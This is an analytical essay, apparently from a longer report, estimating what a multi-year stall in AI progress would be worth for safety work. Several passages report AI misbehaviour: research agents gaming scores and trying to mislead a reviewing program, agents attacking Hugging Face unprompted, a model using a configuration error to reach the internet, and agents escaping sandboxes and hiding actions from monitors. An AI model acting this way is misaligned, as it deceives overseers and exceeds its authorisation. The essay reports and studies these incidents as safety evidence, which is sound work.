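Yudkowsky and Soares would use a long halt to make people more intelligent and then leave alignment to them, because they think even today's geniuses are not good enough. Carlsmith calls this plan "pause and enhance". He expects any version that works on biological brains to take more than a decade.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) compares ways to produce many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He considers germline engineering the most promising, which means making a baby from a cell that has many genetic variants associated with a high IQ. By his calculation, scientists already know enough of these variants to add about 50 IQ points, or a little over three standard deviations, which is less than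 half of his target. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to reset the chemical markings on the cell's DNA so that a healthy child develops.

Then, as he puts it, "the baby has to grow up". He allows 15–20 years for that, because the mathematician John von Neumann was making significant contributions at around 20. If the missing biology took ten years, the first enhanced people would start work 25–30 years from now, and they would still have to solve the alignment problem. In a later *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen says people very commonly object that AGI will probably arrive within a decade or two. He largely accepts that enhanced children would be too late if AGI came within 15 years, but he thinks AGI could take much longer and that speeding up the biology is worthwhile in case it does.

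Making adults smarter would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but the expected gains are smaller. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit for editing genes in adult brains is a gain of two or three standard deviations in intelligence. When a reader suggested starting with smaller gains, Benson-Tilsen replied that even a suddenly smarter adult might need about ten years to train in a new field. Implants that link distant parts of the brain would probably need more than a million connections to help much, and current ones have fewer than 10,000.

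Brain emulation, which means copying a particular person's brain into software, could produce many fast researchers. One reader of the survey cited a prediction market that gave it a 48% chance by 2039, and another replied that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away. Carlsmith thinks emulations that people could trust are still quite far off, though he notes that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem and that advanced AI could speed it up. Benson-Tilsen warns of a danger specific to this method, which is that a partly successful emulation could itself be a major advance towards AGI, so a project meant to make use of a stall might end the stall.

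Benson-Tilsen says the figures in his summary table are made up. Most time estimates in this field should carry the same warning, including the ten years given above for the missing biology. But the time children take to grow up is known, so germline engineering could not help during a stall much shorter than 25 years unless the biology were ready beforehand.

### How quickly the risk would have to fall

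Another estimate of the necessary length starts from how much risk a year of work removes. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 95%, and each year of a stall removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. The table gives the years needed to reach three lower levels of risk.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Years to reach 85% | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
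| 1% | 11 | 64 | 224 |
| 5% | 2 | 13 | 44 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 21 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 3 | 10 |

In the earlier survival formula, a ten-year stall raised the pessimist's chance of survival from 5% to 15%, which requires a rate of only 1.1% a year. To make survival more likely than not within ten years, the rate would have to be above 6%. Nobody has measured the rate, and people who agree that the risk is 95% could easily have estimates of the rate that differ by a factor of ten.

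In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar model to work out how long humanity should wait before launching superintelligence. He counted only the interests of people now alive. Waiting harms them because many will die of diseases that a safe superintelligence could cure. He assumed that people would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with a safe one. Under those assumptions, launching immediately gives people more expected years of life than never launching if the risk of annihilation is below about 97%.

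If people can choose the date, they should wait for as long as each year's gain in safety outweighs that year's deaths. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks (0.69 if it halves every year). With constant rates, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*r* + *m*₀).

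In Bostrom's model, someone who puts the initial risk of catastrophe at 95% should wait about five years if the risk halves every year, 15 years if it falls by a tenth each year, and 31 years if it falls by a hundredth. If waiting doesn't reduce the risk, they should launch the AI at once. The best delay is under ten years for most starting risks and rates of progress, but it is longer for someone who thinks the risk is high and expects slow progress. So even a model that ignores future generations can support a very long stall.

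Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight, so he tolerates longer delays. He assumes a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity's future, and a 0.75% yearly chance that an average person dies. Waiting is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year, depending on whose interests count. He thinks this would be quite easy for several years, but perhaps not for decades, because researchers would make the easiest improvements first.

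### Early years and late years

The estimates so far assume that each year of research removes the same share of the remaining risk, whatever systems the researchers have to work with. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a year of research is worth more when dangerous systems are close. He was considering what happens if somebody makes AI improve faster now, the opposite of a stall. Investment, chip-making and training researchers all take time, so bringing current progress forward by one year might bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year. People would lose a year now and get half a year back later, so they would break even if a later year were worth twice as much.

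Christiano thought that faster progress had probably become harmful around the time of GPT-3, though less so than people assume. But he also guessed that most safety work at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to the danger, which would greatly reduce the value of a stall. In the earlier example of an overhang, cheaper chips let developers skip one year of progress after a ten-year stall. If a year of safety work during the stall is worth half as much as a year close to the danger, researchers gain the equivalent of five late years and lose one, for a net gain of four. If it is worth a tenth as much, they gain only the equivalent of the one year they lose.

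The slowdown that Christiano describes after rapid progress may not be real. Someone who had looked at data on AI and other technologies replied that large advances did not seem to slow later progress, although the analysis was preliminary and unpublished. If that is right, a year lost now or gained in a stall would not be offset by a later change in the pace of progress.

However, there are good reasons to expect research to be more productive in the last years before dangerous AI. *Slowing AI*, a series of posts, notes that researchers in those years can use stronger models, have a better idea of what the dangerous system will look like, and work in a larger field. Companies and governments are also more likely to take the risk seriously. The author thinks the advantage depends on the goal, and is unsure how large it is even for a particular goal.

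Bostrom builds the same idea into a more detailed model. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, and he assumes that safety research makes moderate progress. Once developers have built AGI but not released it, researchers can examine it directly and use it to help with safety work. He assumes very fast progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, moderate progress for several years, and very slow progress after that. In this model, a short pause between building AGI and releasing it is often worth more than the same amount of time beforehand, and it can even make sense to hurry towards AGI and then pause. A stall provides time at the wrong point in this schedule, because it ends before researchers can study AGI itself. But the schedule is an assumption, and anyone who expects AGI to deceive or overpower the people studying it has reason to doubt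 that progress would be so fast.

Carlsmith also expects the first years of a delay to be the most valuable. This is compatible with Christiano's view, because research can become more valuable as models improve and still bring diminishing returns while models stay the same. Each new model gives safety researchers new behaviour to study and a better assistant. During a stall they get neither, so they will probably achieve less in the tenth year than in the first.

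Carlsmith warns against imagining restraint as a single pause in which researchers make a lot of progress before the race resumes unchanged. He would prefer rules that apply at every level of capability and allow the next step only when it is safe enough. A stall is that kind of single pause, but it has one practical advantage over a ban, because researchers can run any experiments they like on the best available models, while a ban has to separate safety research from forbidden capabilities work.

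### Carry-over

If a different kind of AI ends the stall, some of the safety work done during it will be useless. Suppose 30% of that work applies to the new method. A ten-year stall would then produce three years' worth of useful work. If making the new method safe takes ten years' worth, the stall would have to last about 33 years.

The 30% would be an average over different kinds of work. A map of the circuits inside one language model might be of little use for understanding a system that learns the way a brain does. Methods for testing whether any system is deceiving its supervisors would probably carry over better, and enhanced researchers could work on whatever came next. If half of the effort goes to work with 10% carry-over and half to work with 50%, the average is 30%. Putting all of it into the second kind would yield five useful years instead of three. This assumes researchers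 can make equally good progress without a particular system to study, which has been difficult in much of alignment theory.

Carry-over is also one reason early years are worth less than late ones, so applying the full 30% to years already discounted in Christiano's way would count some of the same effect twice.

### A stall at the level of late 2026

The value of a stall also depends on how capable AI is when it begins. If progress had stopped with GPT-3 in 2020, people would have had to do nearly all the safety research themselves. By 2026, AI models could do some of that research.

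In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each one, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the behaviour out of a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read the research literature, chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

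On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline)/(optimum − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. Results of 80%, 80% and 20% have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 50%. A method that fails completely on one test scores zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

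For all ten behaviours, the agents' leading method also improved the model on a test they had not been told about. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each on a proposal. The proposals covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents beat the best human proposal for each, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

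The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in some they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Chen and colleagues first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and restricts the claim to failures that researchers already understand well.

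In a further experiment, closer to what people would need during a stall, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit measured only those ten behaviours, so the result doesn't show that 60 hours of this work can replace Anthropic's usual process.

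If AI stopped improving at this level, then within months agents could probably work through every failure that has a good test. After that, progress would depend on people thinking of new failures and building tests for them. Suppose agents can do half of all safety work, three times as fast as people. Research overall then goes 1.5 times as fast, so a ten-year stall contains 15 years of work, or 4.5 useful years if 30% of it carries over. Even if the agents did their half instantly, the stall would yield only six useful years. Chen and colleagues likewise expect trouble with failures that nobody has seen yet, and some of those will appear only in systems more capable than any that exist during the stall.

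A stall would help most with slow experiments. Chen and colleagues worry that some failures show up only when an agent works for days at a time, so alignment research may get its results more slowly than capabilities research. When new models appear every few months, a year-long experiment is out of date before it ends, but in a stall its results would still apply to the best models in use. Researchers would also have years to learn how a fixed set of AI assistants cheats and to build better monitors, which is much harder when the assistants keep improving.

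However, a stall at this level would leave some dangers in place. Attackers could still use current models to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and more attackers might gain that ability. If the computing power needed for a given performance continued to halve every eight months, training a model as good as today's best would take an eighth of today's computing power after two years and less than a thirty-thousandth after ten. Defenders would benefit because attackers' tools would stop improving, and they could gradually repair the weaknesses that those tools find. Carlsmith worries more about biological weapons, because AI may spread the ability to make them more quickly than defences improve. He sees this as a reason to pause early if people are going to pause at all.

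These dangers add up over a long stall. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of some other existential catastrophe over thirty years is about 3%. If models already in use raised the rate to 0.5%, the thirty-year chance would be about 14%. If humanity then had a 50% chance of surviving AI after the stall, its chance of surviving both would be 43%.

### Two, ten and thirty years

The table compares stalls that begin at roughly the level of late 2026.

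| Work | Two years | Ten years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Fixes for failures that existing tests can measure | Several rounds of slow experiments | Long theoretical programmes |
| Interpretability | Better tools for current models | Reliable diagnosis of current models, if Amodei is right | Tools that depend less on one kind of model |
| Verification | Draft rules and trial inspections | A working treaty, if governments want one early on | Inspections revised as chips and methods change |
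| Human enhancement | Laboratory work only | Perhaps some enhanced adults, with little time to retrain | A first generation of young researchers, if the biology takes ten years or less |
| Useful years of safety work at 30% carry-over | 0.6 | 3 | 9 |

Most of these entries come from people who recommend the work, and none has a track record of similar forecasts to support it. The entries also assume that somebody starts each job as soon as the stall begins. A two-year stall would probably end before most people agreed it had happened, so it would mainly help research already under way.

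A pessimist who thinks ordinary alignment research can succeed should hope for a stall of about ten years, and one who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares needs closer to thirty. Under the rule Alexander uses for trends of unknown cause, a stall that has lasted two years has a 20% chance of reaching ten years and a 7% chance of reaching thirty. If it reaches ten, its chance of reaching thirty rises to one in three. But a 25-year enhancement programme started then would still have five years to go when a thirty-year stall ended.

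## Observed behaviour: what people did with slack time

Estimates of what researchers could finish during a stall assume that somebody starts the work and keeps paying for it, but people might lose interest in AI risk once AI stopped improving. Leicht (2024) predicted in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that many would. He was writing about plateaus that nobody chose, caused by unprofitable products or a technical limit, and he expected them to end eventually.

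Leicht thinks policymakers would relax during a plateau because they would see few new harms or striking advances. Companies would press governments to cut safety rules so that progress could start again. Leicht also thinks officials would distrust advocates' old and new proposals if the dangers those advocates had predicted hadn't arrived.

He worries about this because the end of a plateau could be unusually dangerous. He describes an overhang of adoption as well as one of computing power. Faults in early chatbots did little damage because hardly anyone depended on them. After a plateau, companies would already have built AI into their customer service and office software, and could quickly switch to a new generation of models. People would then discover the new models' faults in systems they relied on.

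Leicht argues for the prediction without citing cases. Several periods since 2000 are relevant to it, though some of the delays were deliberate and one period had no delay.

### Backlash and money

Advocates could lose funding as well as influence. Benjamin Todd has pointed out that the wealth of many AI safety donors rises and falls with AI shares. A crash could therefore shrink their donations just as the public was deciding that those who warned about AI had fallen for a bubble.

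The largest donors fit this description. In a survey of AI safety funding, Stephen McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on the field in 2023, more than any other donor. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which is presumably mostly in the company's shares. Those shares rose 15.9% on 30 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and they could fall as fast.

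Donors publish too little about their holdings for anyone to calculate the whole field's exposure to AI shares. Suppose these shares make up 60% of the wealth behind safety donations and fall by 78%, as the Nasdaq index did between March 2000 and October 2002. The donors would lose 47% of their money. If they had been giving away 5% a year, they could keep their donations constant by giving 9.4% of what remained. A crash therefore need not cut safety budgets immediately, but donors would have to believe that the extra years were worth funding.

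Safety researchers have already lost one big donor suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, had committed about $160 million to various causes by September 2022. When the exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of its grants. Cryptocurrency caused that collapse, so other donors still had the wealth to replace some of the money. An AI crash would hit most of those donors at once. It would also hit the safety teams inside AI companies, whose salaries and computing power come from the same investors as the rest of the company's funding.

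A stall could happen without a crash if existing models stayed profitable. Donors might then lose little, but the overhang would keep growing, so a pessimist can't easily have both well-funded safety research and a small overhang.

### Little pressure and little money, 2000–2012

Between 2000 and 2012, hardly anyone expected dangerous AI soon or funded research on it. Seb Farquhar's tally for the Centre for Effective Altruism put the field's spending at less than $2 million in 2014, and it was presumably lower before that. This slack time was unchosen, since nobody had slowed AI development to create it.

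The few people involved mostly wrote theory. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He and others later worked on decision theory for machines that can predict one another. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012.

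Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument is one reason developers now test whether models resist shutdown. Yudkowsky's proposal and the decision theory play almost no part in how companies train models today. Some of the period's most useful work came from people who weren't trying to prevent a catastrophe. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published methods for inferring goals from behaviour, and in 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone described a way to train a program through a person's approval and disapproval. Companies now train chatbots with a method descended from Knox and Stone's.

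This weakly supports the earlier guess that perhaps 30% of safety work carries over to a new kind of AI. When neural networks took over after 2012, the arguments about goals in general held up better than detailed proposals did. People with time to spare had also helped to build a community that went on to help start a leading AI laboratory, which was an unwelcome result. DeepMind's founders used the 2010 annual conference of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, to approach Peter Thiel, who became an early investor.

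A stall beginning in the late 2020s would differ in ways that mostly favour safety research. There would be many more researchers, and they would have capable models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because it was unclear what anyone would do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks current models are good enough to study that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His company had good commercial reasons not to pause in 2023, but the history of the earlier period supports his point about needing capable models to study.

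### The six months after March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause.

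No laboratory paused because of the letter. Google merged its two AI divisions in April and announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. In July Meta released Llama 2, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI. Three days after the requested six months ended, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

Some laboratories also started safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to solve superintelligence alignment within four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get enough computing power. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development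 and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Governments did more about AI safety in 2023 than in any earlier year. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, which became the AI Safety Institute in November. The White House got seven companies to make voluntary safety commitments in July, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October. The European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models to its draft AI law. The British institute still exists under a slightly different name and the European duties became law, but President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

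Nobody chose a delay in these months, but users saw little improvement in the most capable systems. No company released a model that people widely judged better than GPT-4 until early 2024. This lack of visible progress was not enough to produce complacency. 2023 was a very busy year for AI policy, because GPT-4 had just startled people and nearly everyone expected something stronger to follow.

### GPT-5 and the belief in a stall

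In August 2025 many people concluded that AI systems had stopped improving, although progress was continuing. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and users who had expected a leap as large as the one to GPT-4 were disappointed. Within a week The New Yorker had published an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

Officials drew political conclusions just as quickly, within a few days. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and described evenly matched competition between similar models as perhaps the best case. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now effectively disproved. Leicht had predicted this cry-wolf effect a year earlier.

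Policies that changed as a result are much harder to find. Before GPT-5 came out, Republicans in Congress had tried to stop states from regulating AI, and the Senate had rejected that attempt 99 to 1 in July. They tried again in the autumn and failed, and in December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he fought the 2025 attempt publicly because it would have blocked state rules without any federal law to replace them. Trump also allowed Nvidia to sell more powerful chips to China that December. That decision is easier to defend if dangerous AI is far away, but he had already approved sales of a weaker chip before GPT-5.

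Meanwhile, California's governor signed a law on the safety of the most advanced models in September, and New York's governor signed a similar one in December. So people who already opposed regulation gained an argument, but it didn't stop supporters from getting these laws passed.

The belief in a stall lasted only about three months, until Google and Anthropic released clearly better models in November. A legislature can hardly change course in that time, so the episode supports Leicht's prediction about what people would say but barely tests the prediction about deregulation. It also suggests that political attention depends more on what people expect from AI in the next few years than on how fast it is improving. In a real stall, expectations would fall and stay low, and opponents of regulation would have years to use the argument.

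### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It argued that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that paused alone would only fall behind. Semafor reported an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work within months.

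OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks. The immediate cause was an incident in July, when a swarm of its agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without having been given it as a target. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI cited this attack and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability defined in its safety policy. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

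Both companies spent much of the time on containment. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI introduced tools meant to alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolved the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks actions resembling an escape attempt and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams stopped developing new features, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

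The summer's work didn't prevent another escape. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

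Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

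Anthropic's next delay was longer and, by its own account, did not follow an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time mainly to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur also reports that the company had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

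Amodei also announced an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors.

### How much the chosen delays were worth

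Nobody outside Anthropic can verify the six-week pause in pre-training. One reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had just finished one round of pre-training and was moving on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another pointed to the transfer of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice for a company even if the pause was already due.

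Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, adds that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, listing it among the risks to investors in the documents for its stock market listing. The author takes this as evidence that the company really did delay something, since a false statement there would carry legal risk. He also notes that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so customers saw no slowdown.

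The delay probably gained very little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, about 6% of its length, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continued. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller experiments had not stopped and would make up part of the lost time.

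Lifland expects more from waiting periods. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to its 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60–90 days from every leading developer. Lifland estimates this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore an agreement with China.

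Research had also sped up around the time of these pauses. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and, according to ETV Bharat, thought the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Even if a six-week delay stopped all progress, a company working at twice its old pace would still make as much progress in half a year as it used to make in about nine months.

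The pauses were small, but they are good evidence about how people behave when companies choose to delay. The companies had decided to wait until certain safety work was finished, so they moved people to that work, and engineers who wanted their old jobs back had a reason to finish it. In a stall, nobody has that reason, and managers would probably want the 150 product engineers to help restart progress.

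Money was also plentiful. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, and ABC News reports that the price rose on the day of Amodei's announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors think of safety. It does suggest that they didn't see six weeks as a serious loss. They might feel differently about paying hundreds of safety staff after two years without a better model.

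By early December 2026 OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models, without internet access. Anthropic planned to start pre-training in January but said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Outside evaluators had begun work inside the company. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. UA.News notes that they did not say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Congress had not passed the law that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted.

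### Preparation between epidemics

The intervals between epidemics are a better comparison for a delay that nobody chose. The SARS outbreak ended in 2003 and the West African Ebola epidemic in 2016, and nobody decided how long it would be before the next pandemic.

Funding for preparedness rose quickly after emergencies and then declined. In December 2014 the US Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency funds for Ebola, and the government committed about $1 billion of it over five years to helping other countries detect and stop outbreaks. By early 2018 that money was running out, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was preparing to reduce this work in 39 of 49 countries, though Congress later replaced some of the funding. In the United States, federal grants to prepare hospitals for emergencies fell from $515 million in 2004 to about $276 million in 2020. Grants to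 state and local health departments fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, and inflation made the real cuts to both programmes larger. Both grew after the anthrax attacks of 2001 and cover much more than epidemics, but preparing for epidemics was part of their purpose.

Some research was also abandoned. By 2016 a team in Texas had a SARS vaccine it wanted to test in people, but couldn't find anyone to pay for the trial.

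Other people used the years before COVID-19 well. South Korea had 186 cases of MERS, a related disease, in 2015, and afterwards changed its law so that officials could approve new tests in an emergency. In 2020 it approved a COVID-19 test about two weeks after its first case. Several governments and foundations set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations in January 2017 with $460 million. The coalition soon funded a MERS vaccine at Oxford that used the same method as the university's later COVID-19 vaccine. American scientists working on MERS also learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape, and several of the first COVID-19 vaccines depended on that.

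General readiness declined where it depended on new money every year, while a changed law, an organisation with its own funds and a finished piece of research were still there when people needed them. For AI, this favours work that doesn't need new funding each year. The comparison probably makes the prospects for AI policy look better than they are, because few experts doubted after Ebola that there would be another epidemic, whereas in an AI stall many would argue in good faith that the danger had never been real.

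### What the cases imply for *s*₁

None of these periods was a stall after years of rapid progress. The years 2000–2012 did not follow a boom. In 2023 people expected rapid progress, in 2025 they wrongly believed it had stalled, and in 2026 the delays were deliberate and lasted weeks. Four such different cases and a comparison from public health are not enough to estimate a frequency.

Omohundro's argument and the MERS research both came out of unchosen time, so people don't always waste it, but the hospital grants show that good use isn't guaranteed. A pessimist therefore has to guess how much of a stall people would use well, and that guess has a large effect on what the stall is worth.

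Let *u* be the chance that people use a stall well. Then

*s*₁ = *u*·*s*used + (1 − *u*)·*s*wasted,

where *s*used and *s*wasted are the chances of survival after a well-used stall and a wasted one. Suppose for illustration that these are 25% and 3%, the second being lower than the 5% chance without a stall because of overhang and complacency. To reach the 15% used for *s*₁ earlier, *u* would have to be about 55%. If *u* is only 20%, *s*₁ is 7.4%, and a 15% chance of a stall adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the total chance of survival instead of 1.5. Below about 9%, a stall does more harm than good. The cases fit a *u* of 20% about as well as one of 50%.

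### Rules that take effect without a new decision

Leicht proposes building capacity before a plateau. He wants regulators to have the staff, access and tools to follow the field however it develops, and advocates to admit openly that a plateau is possible, so that one would not discredit them. Britain, the United States and the European Union already have some of this regulatory capacity in offices that test or supervise advanced models. These offices would continue through a plateau as long as they were funded.

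Several laws would also take effect on schedule. New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027 and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois requires audits from 2028. The European Union's rules for high-risk uses of AI apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. If a stall began in early 2027, all of these except New York's would start during it, even if no legislator was worried about AI at the time. Complacent legislators might even be less likely to repeal them, since repealing a law also takes effort and votes.

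The European dates could slip again, however. The rules were due in August 2026 and August 2027, and European governments postponed them by 16 and 12 months while AI was improving quickly and the public was paying attention. During a stall, companies could argue that the rules addressed a danger that had failed to appear. Congress could also override American state laws. Amodei argues that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further, but an industry short of money might well lobby for one that stops them.

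The laws also differ in how much they matter to a pessimist. Europe's high-risk rules mostly concern uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The state laws are more relevant, but they were written for today's methods. California's covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If a stall ended with a system that took as little compute to train as Byrnes expects, its developers would not have to report anything under that law.
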